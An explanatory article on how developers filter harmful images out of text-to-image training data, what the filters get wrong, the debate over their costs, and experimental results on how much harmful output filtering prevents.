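# What safety filtering of training data costs generative image models, and who bears the cost

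## How training images are filtered for safety

Text-to-image models generate a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train them on hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web by software. Any such collection includes pornography, gore and other material that developers don't want the model to draw. Training-data filtering means removing those images before training. There are too many images to check by hand, so developers use a safety classifier, a separate model that scores each image for harmful content, and discard every image that scores above a chosen threshold.

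The classifier misses some harmful images and removes some harmless ones. At a strict setting, most of the images it removes can be harmless. Much of the argument over filtering is about this removal of harmless images.

### What a model learns from captioned images

A typical image generator has two main parts. A text encoder turns a caption or prompt into numbers, and an image-generating network uses those numbers to produce a picture that fits the text.

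Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes how Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and alter) from 2022, learns from images and captions. In each training step, the software takes an image, compresses it to an eighth of its height and width, and adds random noise. The network receives the noisy version and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the noise that was added. The first phase ran for 550,000 steps of 2,048 images each, so the network made more than a billion predictions. Once trained, the network can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, guided by the prompt.

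Stability AI used a finished text encoder and kept it fixed while training the rest of the model. Newer systems often do the same. For example, the model that Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained for *No Safe Dose* pairs a frozen text encoder with an image network of 1.2 billion parameters. In such a design, filtering the training images affects only the image network. The encoder keeps whatever it learned from its own training data, so a filtered model may still turn the word "naked" into informative numbers even though its image network has seen few pictures to go with them.

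Generative models are also trained to match how often things appear in their training data. A filter that removes more pictures of one kind of person than of another therefore changes whom the model tends to draw, even when the prompt has nothing to do with sex or violence.

### Building a filter

In 2022, OpenAI published an unusually full description of how it filtered the training data for its image model DALL·E 2. The company filtered training images for graphic violence and sexual content, reusing a method from its earlier image model GLIDE.

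Filtering starts with a written specification of what belongs in each category, and whether an image counts as "unsafe" depends heavily on which definition the developer adopts. Friedrich and colleagues ran LlavaGuard, a safety classifier with nine categories of harm, over 7.94 million images, and it flagged 1.2% of them. They then built a stricter set that admitted an image only if three other classifiers also passed it, which removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had called safe. At least two of the three extra classifiers agreed on only 1.0% of those images, so nearly all of the additional removals were images that only one of the three had flagged.

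Once it had a specification, OpenAI collected a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category and trained a first classifier on them. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes, so OpenAI next used active learning, which means finding the images the classifier gets wrong and having people label them. It searched for false positives and false negatives separately.

To find harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged, the company set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged almost every harmful image and many harmless ones. Human labellers then reviewed the flagged images. Most were harmless, so labelling them corrected the classifier's errors and limited how much disturbing material the labellers saw. This method doesn't catch harmful images that the classifier misses, because those never reach the labellers.

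To reduce the number of harmful images the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled data, and noted which known harmful images the versions tended to pass as safe. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and sent them to the labellers. With enough computing power, each round took minutes.

What remains is to choose the threshold and run the classifier over the whole dataset. Three quantities describe the result:

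- **Recall** is the share of harmful images that the classifier catches.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged images that really are harmful.

A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and usually lowers precision. OpenAI chose to favour recall because developers can always add something to a model later by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further on more images), while removing something it has learned is much harder.

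The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that someone does the later teaching. Stability AI did so after finding that a strict filter had sharply cut the number of people in its training data. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the company relaxed the filter and fine-tuned the model within weeks. The asymmetry also creates a risk for open-weight models, because if abilities are easy to add, anyone who downloads the model can add unwanted ones.

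OpenAI moved away from the recall-first setting with DALL·E 3, loosening the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and adding narrower ones for sub-categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI's stated reasons were that the change enlarged the training set and reduced a bias against generating women, whose pictures had made up a disproportionate share of what the sexual-content filter removed.

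### Why most of the removed images can be harmless

The DALL·E 2 filter removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. Even a good classifier can produce this result, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a developer has 100 million images, of which 1.2% are harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 4%. The 1.2% comes from the LlavaGuard count above, and the other numbers are made up.

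| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,140,000 | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Harmless | 3,952,000 | 94,848,000 | 98,800,000 |
| All images | 5,092,000 | 94,908,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter removes about 5.1 million images, and about 78% of them are harmless. The cause is the base rate. Harmless images outnumber harmful ones by more than eighty to one, so a small error rate among the many produces more removals than a high success rate among the few. If p is the share of harmful images in the data, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

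harmless share of removals = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp].

If the developer halved the false positive rate to 2%, 63% of the removed images would still be harmless. Lowering that share to 50% would require a false positive rate of about 1.15%.

The filter reduces the harmful share of the data from 1.2% to about 0.06%. If the developer lowers the threshold until recall reaches 99%, and this doubles the false positive rate to 8%, the filter catches another 48,000 harmful images but discards almost 4 million more harmless ones, or about 82 for each extra harmful image.

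The invented figures are close to OpenAI's, but the match is weak evidence about the real filter. OpenAI did not publish the filter's recall, its false positive rate or the share of harmful images in the original data, and other combinations of these would also give 5%. The example shows only that a fairly accurate classifier can produce what OpenAI described.

It also treats harmless images as interchangeable. Audits have found that classifiers err more often on some groups of people than on others, so the 4 million would not be a random sample.

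### The LAION classifier and "punsafe"

OpenAI kept its classifiers in-house, but many developers of open models relied on a public one from LAION, a grassroots group that in 2022 released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to captioned images. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they tagged potentially offensive images and let users decide whether to remove them. They also tried to filter out illegal content, but the Stanford Internet Observatory later reported links to suspected child abuse images in the dataset, and LAION (2024) then reissued it.

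The NSFW tag ("not safe for work", the usual label for sexual and sometimes violent images) comes from a small classifier built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. According to *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), a three-layer network, trained on about 242,000 examples, converts the output of a frozen CLIP encoder into a single score between 0 and 1. LAION published this score as "punsafe", the probability that an image is unsafe.

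The classifier labels only pornographic and sexualised content "unsafe"; LAION used a separate tool for violence and other harms. LAION's first version of the detector sorted images into five classes ("neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy") and counted the last three as NSFW, so pictures that were merely "sexy" were grouped with pornography.

On a hand-checked test set, that first version caught 96.45% of NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. At those rates, the filter in the invented example above would remove about 9 million images, 87% of them harmless. LAION replaced it with the CLIP-based version. *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the dataset (Beaumont, 2022), gives that version's accuracy as 96.1% on 3,000 test images, half of them unsafe. This figure combines misses and false alarms, and the share of unsafe images on the web is far smaller than in the test set.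 The classifier's results on LAION's English-language images are a somewhat better guide to its false positive rate. At a cut-off of 0.5 it flagged 2.9% of them in total, so its false positive rate on those images cannot have been much above 3%.

Because LAION published scores, each developer had to pick a threshold, and the choices varied widely. Three of the four thresholds described here were called conservative, a label that is not very informative without the share of images removed. Beaumont used 0.5 for the dataset's statistics and called it "pretty conservative". Leu and colleagues used 0.7 in their audit. Stability AI removed everything above 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2 and also called its threshold "conservative". *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, used 0.2, which it also described as conservative, and kept over 90% of LAION-Pop, a small selected subset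 of LAION's data.

NVIDIA still includes the classifier in a toolkit for preparing training data. The toolkit's documentation page, *NSFW Classifier*, advises users to look at a sample of scores and calibrate the threshold for their own purpose.

### Safety filters and quality filters

Safety filters usually run alongside quality filters, which discard images for reasons unrelated to harm, such as low resolution, watermarks, dull composition or mismatched captions. Quality filters often remove many more images than safety filters do. LAION compared each image's CLIP embedding with its caption's and dropped pairs that were too dissimilar, which eliminated about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. By comparison, its NSFW classifier flagged only about 3%.

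Developers also apply safety and aesthetic filters at the same time. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained only on images with a punsafe score of at most 0.1 and a predicted aesthetic score of at least 4.5. If such a model is worse at drawing people than an unfiltered one, researchers cannot tell from that comparison alone which filter is responsible.

A quality filter does not reliably remove unsafe images that a safety filter misses. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited CommonPool, a web dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and found that many images from sexually explicit websites remained after both an NSFW filter and a CLIP quality filter had run.

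### What filtering may cost, and what developers disclose

A safety filter can go wrong in three ways. It may reduce the model's general ability, because it leaves fewer images to learn from and may remove some that are useful for learning things such as how bodies look. It may distort representation, meaning how often and in what way the model depicts a group of people. OpenAI tried to offset this in DALL·E 2 by reweighting, which counts some of the remaining images more heavily. The filter may also fail at its purpose, if the model can still produce the unwanted content from what it learns from the remaining images.

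An outsider judging a particular model's safety filter would want to know its categories, threshold and error rates, and the share of images it removed, ideally broken down by who is in them. Developers' recent documents supply little of this. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a seven-stage filtering process but covers the NSFW filter in one sentence, which lists sexual, violent and other offensive material. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also uses one sentence to mention a pretrained NSFW classifier, alongside its filters for aesthetics and watermarks. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), on an Arabic-language family of models, reports that about 37% of the collected images survived filtering, but that figure reflects removals for low resolution, irrelevant content, watermarks and NSFW material together, so the safety filter's share is unknown.

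OpenAI now publishes less about its training filters than it did in 2022. Its 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* states that the company uses safety classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful content in training, but gives no threshold, error rate or share of data removed. It does give figures for the safeguards that operate after a user enters a prompt. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it covers, 1.09% of deliberately provocative test prompts led to a violating image that the safeguards did not block.

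Open datasets tend to have more detailed documentation. The documentation of *MONET* (2026), a collection for training text-to-image models, lists each processing stage, including NSFW filtering with several classifiers. Its creators have not released the full curation code, but they distribute the original images and captions with the derived labels, so others can relabel the remaining images.

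## Four views on whether filtering is worth its cost

Developers, child-safety groups, researchers and users disagree about whether safety filtering is worth its drawbacks. Some want harmful images removed from the data before training. Others want much less filtering because they think it makes the generated pictures worse. Several researchers accept the need for filters but object to whose images they remove. Another group would keep the data and block harmful pictures later. They often have different models and harms in mind, so some of the positions conflict less than they seem.

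### Filter at the source

The basic case for filtering is that a model will have trouble generating things its training images don't contain. OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2 because an unfiltered model would produce graphic pictures for anyone who asked, and might also produce them by accident in response to an innocent prompt. Since it is hard to remove what a model has already learned, the company preferred to filter out too much data rather than too little.

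This reasoning is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every prompt and picture. Friedrich and colleagues point out that users can remove such checks once the weights are published, which makes measures taken during training more durable. A commenter on *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, complained that a closed service can train on explicit images and then moderate prompts, whereas Stability AI could not moderate prompts and so had to filter the data, which harmed picture quality more.

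Child-safety groups also argue that removing known abuse images from training data is not enough, because a model may produce new ones without having trained on any. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, wrote *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, and several companies, including Stability AI. Thorn's *Three-Month Report Card* (2024) explains that some models can produce abuse imagery by combining adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children. In guidance from 2025, Thorn asks developers to separate child-related content from adult sexual material in image, video and audio data.

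The idea has wide support among developers, at least in their public statements. Thorn (2024) announced that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI, had committed to its principles. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promises to separate the two kinds of image, and Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes the company's approach as closely aligned with Thorn's.

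Separation requires developers to choose whether to remove images of children or NSFW images. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, described the choice when Stable Diffusion 2 came out, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." Stability AI removed NSFW images. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, examined removing images of children instead, partly because "child" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct".

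The combination argument sets no obvious limit on filtering. If a model can build an unwanted picture from harmless parts, a developer can always reduce the risk by removing more of those parts. At the extreme, the developer could remove every picture of a person. According to Creţu and colleagues, GLIDE's developers tried this and then could not get the model to draw people. This probably prevents abuse imagery, but few users would want such a model.

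Another reason for filtering is to protect the people shown in the training images. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, and found images of rape. They ask what rate of such images anyone should accept, since even 0.1% of a billion-image dataset is a million images. The people shown did not agree to this use, and a large model may memorise individual images and reproduce them. These would be reasons to remove the images even if doing so had no effect on the model's other output.

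Creţu and colleagues also report that filtering is now called the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted abilities. The phrase has a narrower meaning in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often use it for retraining a model from scratch without that data. Retraining guarantees that the removed data had no influence on the new model, but the model may still be able to produce something similar. Because generative models generalise beyond their data, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still end up with a model that draws a recognisable Spiderman.

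Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks for this reason. In their view, removing abuse imagery from training data may be necessary but isn't sufficient. So a model can sometimes draw what it never trained on, and most serious advocates of filtering don't claim otherwise. Friedrich and colleagues, for instance, call filtering cheap and effective but insufficient on its own.

### Filter less, because the models get worse

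Many users of open models, and some of their developers, think that filtering has already gone too far. Their best-known argument is that removing every nude from the training data makes a model get limbs wrong, even in pictures that nobody would call indecent. Clothes hide how a body fits together, such as where the hip turns or how the shoulder moves when an arm goes up, so art students practise by drawing nudes even if they only mean to draw clothed people. An image model learns only from pictures, and without nudes it has to infer the body's structure from clothed figures.

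Complaints of this kind followed the release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, when users shared pictures of badly deformed people. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that some users blamed Stability AI's censorship. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* found the same explanation on Reddit. Its reporter thought the assumption was understandable, mostly because Stability AI had been criticized so much for the content of its earlier training data. That criticism gave the company a motive to filter strictly, but it doesn't show that filtering caused the deformities. The Decoder reported that the model had trouble with people lying on grass, and with poses and words that rarely appear in the training data. A filter might make reclining poses rare, but they may also be rare in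 ordinary web photographs.

People who make the anatomy argument often combine two claims that have different remedies. One is that nude figures provide information that clothed ones don't, which would mean developers have to put some nudes back. The other is that strict filters discard so many ordinary pictures of people that the model has too few left to learn from. If so, a more accurate classifier would solve the problem without restoring the nudes. OpenAI's experience fits the second claim better, since it expected improved filters to let it recover some of the harmless images it had removed.

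The comparison with art students supports the first claim only loosely. A model trains on a vast number of photographs, which presumably include swimmers, dancers and wrestlers, so it can learn about bodies from those. Life drawing also isn't pornography, so a developer could in principle keep statues, paintings and medical images while removing explicit photographs, if the classifier could tell them apart. The argument is still a reasonable hypothesis about what the training images need to contain. A good test of it would remove only the nudes and keep the number of clothed people fixed.

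Some users would object to filtering even if it never made the pictures worse. When Stability AI removed NSFW images from its data, the community behind a model called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. The Decoder quoted a moderator of the group who wrote, "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything," and thought that new tools should not be either. This objection is about who decides what people may draw, so it can't be settled by evidence about picture quality.

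Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model to add NSFW content, and that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that contained both such content and children. The second reply works against people who want both, but not against someone who would accept a model that draws only adults. A commenter at The Algorithmic Bridge objected to the first reply, saying that only companies could afford that kind of training. This is no longer true for small additions, since Creţu and colleagues say efficient fine-tuning typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. That makes the filter easier to get around for artists and abusers alike.

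User anger is also a poor measure of how much harm safety filtering does. Much of the protest over Stable Diffusion 2 was about artists' names no longer working in prompts. Mostaque attributed this to a new text encoder, not to the removal of any images.

### Repair filters that misjudge groups

Filtering harms some groups more than others because classifiers make more mistakes on pictures of them. All three NSFW classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Image datasets already tend to contain fewer women, so a filter that wrongly removes more of them widens the gap, and models trained on unbalanced data can exaggerate the imbalance. Leu and colleagues also worry about artists, who lose visibility and income when a platform's software flags non-sexual pictures of the female body. They still consider automatic filters necessary,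 and they want developers to correct the disparities.

People need some agreement on which images count as NSFW before they can correct a filter's errors or measure its false positive rate. Leu and colleagues ask which exposed body parts make an image NSFW, how far the answer should depend on culture and context, and how to treat statues and classic works of art. LAION decided one such question when it had its first detector count merely "sexy" pictures as NSFW.

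OpenAI also suspected that the web shows women in sexualised settings more often than men, in which case even a classifier that made no mistakes would remove more images of women than of men. A better classifier can't fix that, though reweighting might.

Hong and colleagues make the most general version of the argument, that every data filter encodes an ideology about which data are good. Developers tend to treat quality as an inherent property of the data, which lets them blame the state of the world for exclusions they chose. The filter that Hong and colleagues audited was well regarded because models trained on the data it selected did well on standard image-recognition tests, but its users had not explained why those tests mattered more than, for example, fairness.

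Hong and colleagues studied a quality filter, not a safety filter. They think the safety filter applied before it may also exclude some groups disproportionately, but they didn't test this, so their reasoning applies to safety filters more readily than their findings do. They recommend that developers design filters to keep varied and non-stereotypical images of marginalised groups, justify the filtering criteria, and test each filter for bias. Because filters also miss some problematic images, they want people to have ways to get those images taken down afterwards.

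Birhane and colleagues object both to careless filtering and to training on raw data. They warn that, without careful attention to context, filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences", but they also found the raw data full of images that sexualise women, especially Black and Asian women. They see a deeper problem in how much less it costs to collect images than to clean them. LAION estimated that $5,000 would pay for at least another billion samples, while careful filtering takes far more money and labour and distresses the people who do it. Birhane and colleagues therefore ask whether an organisation should collect a dataset that it can't clean, though they acknowledge that a rule against it might leave large datasets to large companies. The question raises the option of deliberately assembling a smaller collection instead of scraping the web and removing the worst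 of it, which most of the debate over filters ignores.

### Keep the data and block harm later

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* for leaving harmful images in the training data and steering the model away from such content when it generates images. The developer writes a short description of the unwanted content, and the model uses what it learned about that content in training to avoid producing it.

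Part of their case is that inappropriate content is hard to define. A filter commits the developer to one definition before training, but societies disagree about what is offensive, their norms change, and different uses, such as a children's drawing app and a horror-film studio, need different limits. A developer can't train a new model from scratch for each customer. Concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, costs less but has a similar limitation, whereas a developer can rewrite an instruction at any time. Checking prompts fails when an innocent prompt produces an offensive picture. Checking finished pictures catches more of these, but it wastes computing power and frustrates users.

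Brack and colleagues also make the bolder claim that exposure to harmful content during training helps a model distinguish it from acceptable content and so avoid it. The evidence for this is thin. In their own tests, the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1 did at least as well under such instructions as the unfiltered earlier versions. The versions also use different text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it doesn't support the idea that a model needs harmful training images to avoid producing them. The tests better support the more modest claim that instructions reduced unwanted images by more than Stable Diffusion 2's filter did.

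An instruction only helps if somebody uses it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. Bogen and colleagues think all methods of suppressing outputs will be imperfect, partly because no technical measure can anticipate what people will later do with a picture. Birhane and colleagues had raised a moral objection two years before Brack's paper appeared. They doubted that progress in AI requires "feeding models with the online world's ugliness", given that the people who build the systems gain the most and people at the margins of society are harmed most when the systems fail.

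Three of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper (Friedrich, Schramowski and Kersting) later worked on *No Safe Dose*, which recommends filtering. Both papers object to relying solely on filtering, so this is a shift in emphasis more than a reversal. *No Safe Dose* bases its argument partly on the durability of training-time measures in open releases.

### Which views fit together

Developers can filter training data and also repair the filters. OpenAI combined filtering with reweighting, and Leu and colleagues want both filters and repairs. Developers can also combine filtering with later safeguards. Friedrich and colleagues would filter hardest for nudity and sexual content, where training images matter most, and rely more on other measures for hate and self-harm. Thorn's principles likewise cover a model's development, deployment and maintenance.

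People who worry about picture quality have an obvious reason to prefer later safeguards, which leave the training data intact. People who object on grounds of artistic freedom have no such reason, because a blocked image restricts them as much as a model that can't produce it.

Moving the classifier to a later stage doesn't remove its bias, either. One of the three classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited is a safety checker for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it replaces flagged pictures with black ones. If it wrongly flags pictures of women more often, users get fewer pictures of women, whatever the training data contained. But a developer can then replace a bad checker with a better one without retraining the model.

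The conflict is hardest to avoid over adult nudity in open-weight models that can also draw children. Some people think a model needs nudes to learn anatomy, and others think that combining nudes with children invites abuse. The developer can satisfy both only by removing images of children from the training data, which makes the model worse for everyone who wants to draw a family or a school.

### The questions that divide them

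No experiment can settle how to weigh artistic freedom against the risk of abuse. But a good deal of the disagreement depends on matters of fact:

- How much harm does filtering prevent? If a filtered model can still produce most of the unwanted images, or can do so after an hour of fine-tuning, it becomes hard to justify much loss of quality or fairness. The objection to training on pictures of real abuse would remain.
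- Do the pictures get worse? If models trained with and without the filtered images draw people equally well, the anatomy argument fails.
- Do some groups lose more than others, and why? A better classifier can correct unequal errors. It can't correct a definition that treats women's bodies as more indecent than men's, or a web that sexualises women to begin with.
- Do later measures work better? The answer may well differ between a company's own service, where the company sees every prompt, and a downloaded model whose user is trying to get around the safeguards.

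## How much harmful ability filtering removes

Released models give poor evidence of how much filtering reduces harmful output, because developers usually change the data, the text encoder and the network at the same time. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues avoided this problem by training one model many times and changing only the training images. Removing every image a classifier had flagged cut harmful output by about a fifth on prompts designed to produce it, but made no measurable difference on ordinary prompts.

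### The experiment

The training images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures. LlavaGuard had flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers trained one model on all the images and another on only the unflagged ones. For two more models, they repeated flagged images until the unsafe share reached 5% and 9.6%. They also used three smaller training sets to vary the share of unsafe images separately from the number of them.

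Each training run took 100,000 steps of 256 images, or about 26 million predictions. The first phase of Stable Diffusion 2 took more than a billion, so these models are lightly trained. Each model then generated images for 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning chosen to elicit harmful images, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. The unsafe output rate is the share of the generated images that LlavaGuard flagged.

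| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
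| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |

In this experiment, filtering only affected people who were trying to get unsafe pictures. Harmless prompts led to unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, whatever the training data contained. This weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for filtering DALL·E 2, which was that an unfiltered model might produce graphic pictures by accident.

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of picture quality. They used FID, which scores how much a set of generated images differs from real ones (lower is better). The filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. An average like FID can miss damage to particular subjects, and the filter removed 1.2% of the data, less than the 5% that OpenAI removed for DALL·E 2.

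### How large the reduction is

The paper reports that filtering removes about 35% of adversarial risk. That figure compares the filtered model (18.3%) with one whose training data was 5% unsafe (28.2%), a share the researchers created by repeating images. The original collection was 1.2% unsafe, and filtering it lowers the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a cut of about 20%. A developer with similar raw data should expect the smaller figure.

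The paper's "17-fold amplification" figure is even less useful. It is the 20.6% unsafe output rate divided by the 1.2% unsafe share of the training data. But the model trained without flagged images still had an unsafe output rate of 16.6%, so the flagged images account for only about 4 percentage points, or a bit over three times their share of the data. The ratio also depends on the mix of prompts, 90% of which were deliberately adversarial. On harmless prompts, the model trained with flagged images produced a lower share of unsafe images than its training data contained.

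The 20% cut looks fairly reliable. LlavaGuard both chose the images to remove and judged the results, which could have exaggerated the filter's effect, but the researchers rechecked the generated images with three other safety classifiers. Their estimates of the filtered model's share of unsafe images varied widely, from 9.2% to 19.3%, but the reduction from filtering was much more consistent, at between 16% and 23% across all four classifiers.

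The researchers also trained five copies each of the filtered and unfiltered models from different random starting points. The filtered copies averaged 17.7% and the unfiltered ones 21.8%, and the worst filtered copy still did better on average than the best unfiltered one. Single measurements of the filtered copies varied widely, from 11.4% to 20.1%. (In the published table of these measurements, the first row matches the first column exactly for both models, which looks like a copying error, so the exact spread is uncertain.)

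### Why the last one percent matters

Unsafe output rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Going from no unsafe images to 1.2% added 4 points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a saturating curve, in which p is the unsafe share of the training data in percent:

unsafe output rate = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16).

The first number is the rate with no flagged images, and the second is the most that unsafe training images can add to it. Half of that increase occurs by p = 1.2. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven models cover only four different values of p, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The curve summarizes the results conveniently, but it is weak evidence about values of p between those tested.

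With that caution, the curve can be used for a rough estimate of the effect of the invented filter described earlier, which had a recall of 95% and left an unsafe share of about 0.06%. The resulting model would be only about 0.3 points above one trained on no unsafe images. Raising recall to 99% would remove most of that difference, but the filter would also discard almost 4 million more harmless images. If the curve is roughly right, a developer who has already caught most of the harmful images has little to gain from a much stricter threshold, and OpenAI's later decision to loosen its broad filters for DALL·E 3 would have reduced safety only slightly. In a heavily contaminated dataset, halving the unsafe share from 10% to 5% would also achieve almost nothing.

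### Share, number and repetition

A filter that misses a fixed percentage of harmful images leaves more of them behind in a larger dataset. This is a problem if a model responds to the number of unsafe images rather than their share. Models trained on the 8-million and 1-million sets with 1.2% unsafe content produced unsafe output at similar rates (20.6% and 21.5%), although the larger set contained 96,000 unsafe images and the smaller about 12,000. When the researchers put all 96,000 into a set of 1 million, unsafe output rose to 26.2%. They concluded that unsafe output depends on the share of unsafe images, not the number.

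The team acknowledges that this comparison mixes the share of unsafe images with how often each one is repeated. All the runs were equally long, so a model was trained on 1 million images about 26 times but on 8 million only about three times, and each of the 96,000 unsafe images came up eight times as often in the smaller set. To separate share from repetition, the team trained another model on data with 0.6% unsafe images and continued for twice as long. Its unsafe output rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%. A model with 1.2% unsafe data, which had been shown about as many unsafe images in half the time, scored 20.0% on the same prompts.

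This slightly favours the share explanation. The gap is 1.2 points, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and there was only one run at 0.6%. A doubling is also limited evidence about an eightfold difference.

Very small sets of unsafe images can still do damage. The model trained on 100,000 images, only 1,200 of them unsafe, did worse than the full-size model with the same share of unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the small set's lack of variety.

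In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) tried to find the smallest number of images from which a model can learn something specific, such as a person's face or an artist's style. Training a new model for each possible number would have cost millions of dollars, so they used existing models and compared concepts that were common in the training data with rare ones. For each of 400 celebrities, for instance, they estimated how many training images showed that person, generated 1,000 images from prompts with the person's name, and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real one. Resemblance was near zero for people who rarely appeared in the training data and jumped at a certain number of images, which the researchers call the imitation threshold. Across four models, this threshold fell between 200 and 700 images.

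An earlier version of the paper, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), gives separate figures for different subjects. The first Stable Diffusion models needed 112 images to imitate a classical art style, 234 for a politician and 364 for a celebrity. Politicians probably needed fewer than celebrities because they more often appeared alone in the picture. Most of the apparent exceptions were people who had many more pictures under another spelling of their name. The method assumes that every image is equally useful for training and that famous people differ from obscure ones only in how many images they have, neither of which is quite true. The threshold agreed with the judgements of 15 human raters 82.5% of the time.

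Nobody has measured such a threshold for nudity or gore, which are much broader concepts than one face. If the threshold were near 700 images, no realistic filter would get a web-scale dataset below it. The hypothetical dataset above contained 1.2 million harmful images, so a filter would need a recall of 99.94% to leave only 700. Filtering is more likely to work for rare content, such as pictures of one particular victim.

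### Filtering works best on nudity

Friedrich and colleagues also broke down the unsafe pictures by category. The reductions in the table below are calculated from their figures for the unfiltered and fully filtered models.

| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Output of unfiltered model | Output of filtered model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 4.54% | 2.71% | 40% |
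| Sexual content | 13.7% | 3.20% | 2.39% | 25% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 3.72% | 2.92% | 22% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 5.47% | 4.98% | 9% |
| The other five | 6.5% | 3.69% | 3.56% | 4% |

Filtering reduced nudity in the model's output by two fifths but barely reduced violence, which made up nearly a third of the harmful output that remained. The team thinks this is because a model must learn from images what a naked body looks like, whereas whether a scene shows hatred or humiliation depends on context that the text encoder may supply. They would therefore filter most strictly for nudity and sexual content.

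A simpler explanation for hate and self-harm is that the collection contained very few such images to remove. Self-harm accounted for only 0.2% of the flagged images, or roughly 200. To reach a 5% unsafe share, the researchers repeated flagged images equally across the nine categories, which greatly increased the number of images in the rare ones. Self-harm output then rose from 0.18% to 0.82%, and hateful output from 0.45% to 0.99%. The pattern is noisy, since self-harm output fell back to 0.60% at a 9.6% unsafe share. Still, output in these categories does seem to rise when there are enough such images in training, so it would be premature to stop filtering for them.

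### Why a filtered model still draws unsafe pictures

Most of the unsafe output remained after the team removed every flagged image. To check whether LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images, they kept only images that all four classifiers labeled safe, and the rate of unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Part of that small drop may have come from the smaller dataset. When both training sets had 769,000 images, the rate was 13.8% with the stricter filter and 15.3% with the ordinary one.

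The training images were also synthetic, and most came from FLUX, an image generator made by Black Forest Labs. Friedrich works there, and the company supplied some of the computing power. To test real images, the team trained another model on 1.5 million photographs that LlavaGuard had passed as safe. It produced more unsafe pictures, at 23.1%, so the kind of training images made more difference than the filter did. The team didn't train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so nobody yet knows whether the 20% cut found with synthetic images holds for the web photographs that most developers filter.

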